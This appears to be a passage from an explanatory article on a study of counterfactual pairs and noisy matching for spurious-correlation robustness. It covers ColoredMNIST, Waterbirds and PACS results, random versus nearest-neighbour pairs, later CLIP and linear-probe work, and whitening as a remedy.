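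The choice of settings matters on ColoredMNIST. When Bai and colleagues used test-domain data to choose them, the accuracy of noisy matching rose only to 71.4%, while ordinary training, IRM, group DRO and two related methods rose from around 10% to between 20% and 66%. Much of the advantage of noisy matching therefore comes from depending less on test-domain data. However, the researchers had required the method to remove at least one direction, so in-domain validation couldn't select ordinary training.

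The same problem may explain MatchDG's low accuracy on ColoredMNIST. With true pairs, it reached only 18.1%, while noisy matching reached 69.3% with the same kind of pairs. MatchDG uses a penalty, and in-domain validation favours a weak one. Its in-domain accuracy was 79.3%, higher than digit shape alone allows, so the classifier was still using colour.

### Random and nearest-neighbour pairs

Bad counterfactual pairs can make a predictor less accurate than training without pairs. On Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 78.1%, while noisy matching had 52.1% with nearest-neighbour pairs and 26.9% with random pairs. Random pairs also lowered accuracy on PACS by 28 points.

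The claim in the paper's text that random pairs perform well on ColoredMNIST holds only for the runs where the researchers chose the settings on the test domain, which reached 70.6%. With in-domain validation, random pairs reached 17.6%, only about 8 points above ordinary training.

In the running example, random pairs can work if the core feature's noise is small enough. Each training example is paired with a random example of the same class from the test domain. The two have independent noise, so the average squared difference between their core features is 2. For their spurious features it is 18, of which 16 comes from the reversal. The main direction of difference is therefore the spurious one, and removing it gives the right predictor if there are enough pairs. If the core noise had a variance above 9, the core feature would differ more than the spurious one, and the method would remove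 the core feature and leave only the spurious one.

Bai and colleagues explain their results similarly. Digits of one class look much alike, but birds of one class vary in species, pose and size, so a random pair of birds differs in many ways unrelated to the background. True pairs don't have these differences because both images show the same bird.

Another experiment in the paper trained a whole network instead of a linear classifier. Each pair showed the same digit at 0° and 45°, and the test digits were rotated by 90°. Accuracy was 60.5% with ordinary training, 54.5% with IRM and 83.3% with a penalty on differences within pairs. The pairs made up 12.4% of the data, which is many more pairs than the linear theory would require.

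### Later work on pairs and linear probes

As of October 2026, the CLIP results appear not to have been independently replicated. The closest later study is *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), which also uses a small set of label-preserving pairs, often less than 3% of the training data. Some pairs use generated images, such as portraits edited to change the person's gender. Training alternates between ordinary updates and updates that correct differences within pairs. The study supports the idea that a few targeted pairs can be useful, but it doesn't test the projection or its risk bound.

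CLIP can classify images without a labelled training set by comparing each image with a short text description of each class. *From What to How* (2025) found that this method was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features, but considerably worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with misleading text inside images. Part of the spurious weight in a linear classifier thus comes from fitting it to biased data, and CLIP's text-based classifier would be a useful baseline to add to the comparison on Waterbirds.

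Researchers also fit logistic regressions, called linear probes, to the internal activations of language models to find out what information the activations contain. These probes should be vulnerable to spurious cues for the same reasons as any other linear predictor, and training on matched pairs of texts would be a natural remedy. However, no published experiment seems to have measured both how much accuracy a probe loses when a spurious cue shifts and how much of it retraining on matched pairs restores.

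*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (September 2026) proposes whitening, a remedy that needs no counterfactual pairs. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The ridge regression discussed earlier shows one way this can help. The core and spurious features had a correlation of 0.8, and a penalty of λ = 0.6 produced weights of 0.50 and 0.25, although the spurious feature added no information. If the features are whitened first, the same penalty shrinks both true weights by the same factor, which gives 0.63 and 0 on the original features.

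In the main running example, whitening does not change the predictor that least squares or logistic regression finds with unlimited data and no penalty, because whitening is a reversible linear transformation.
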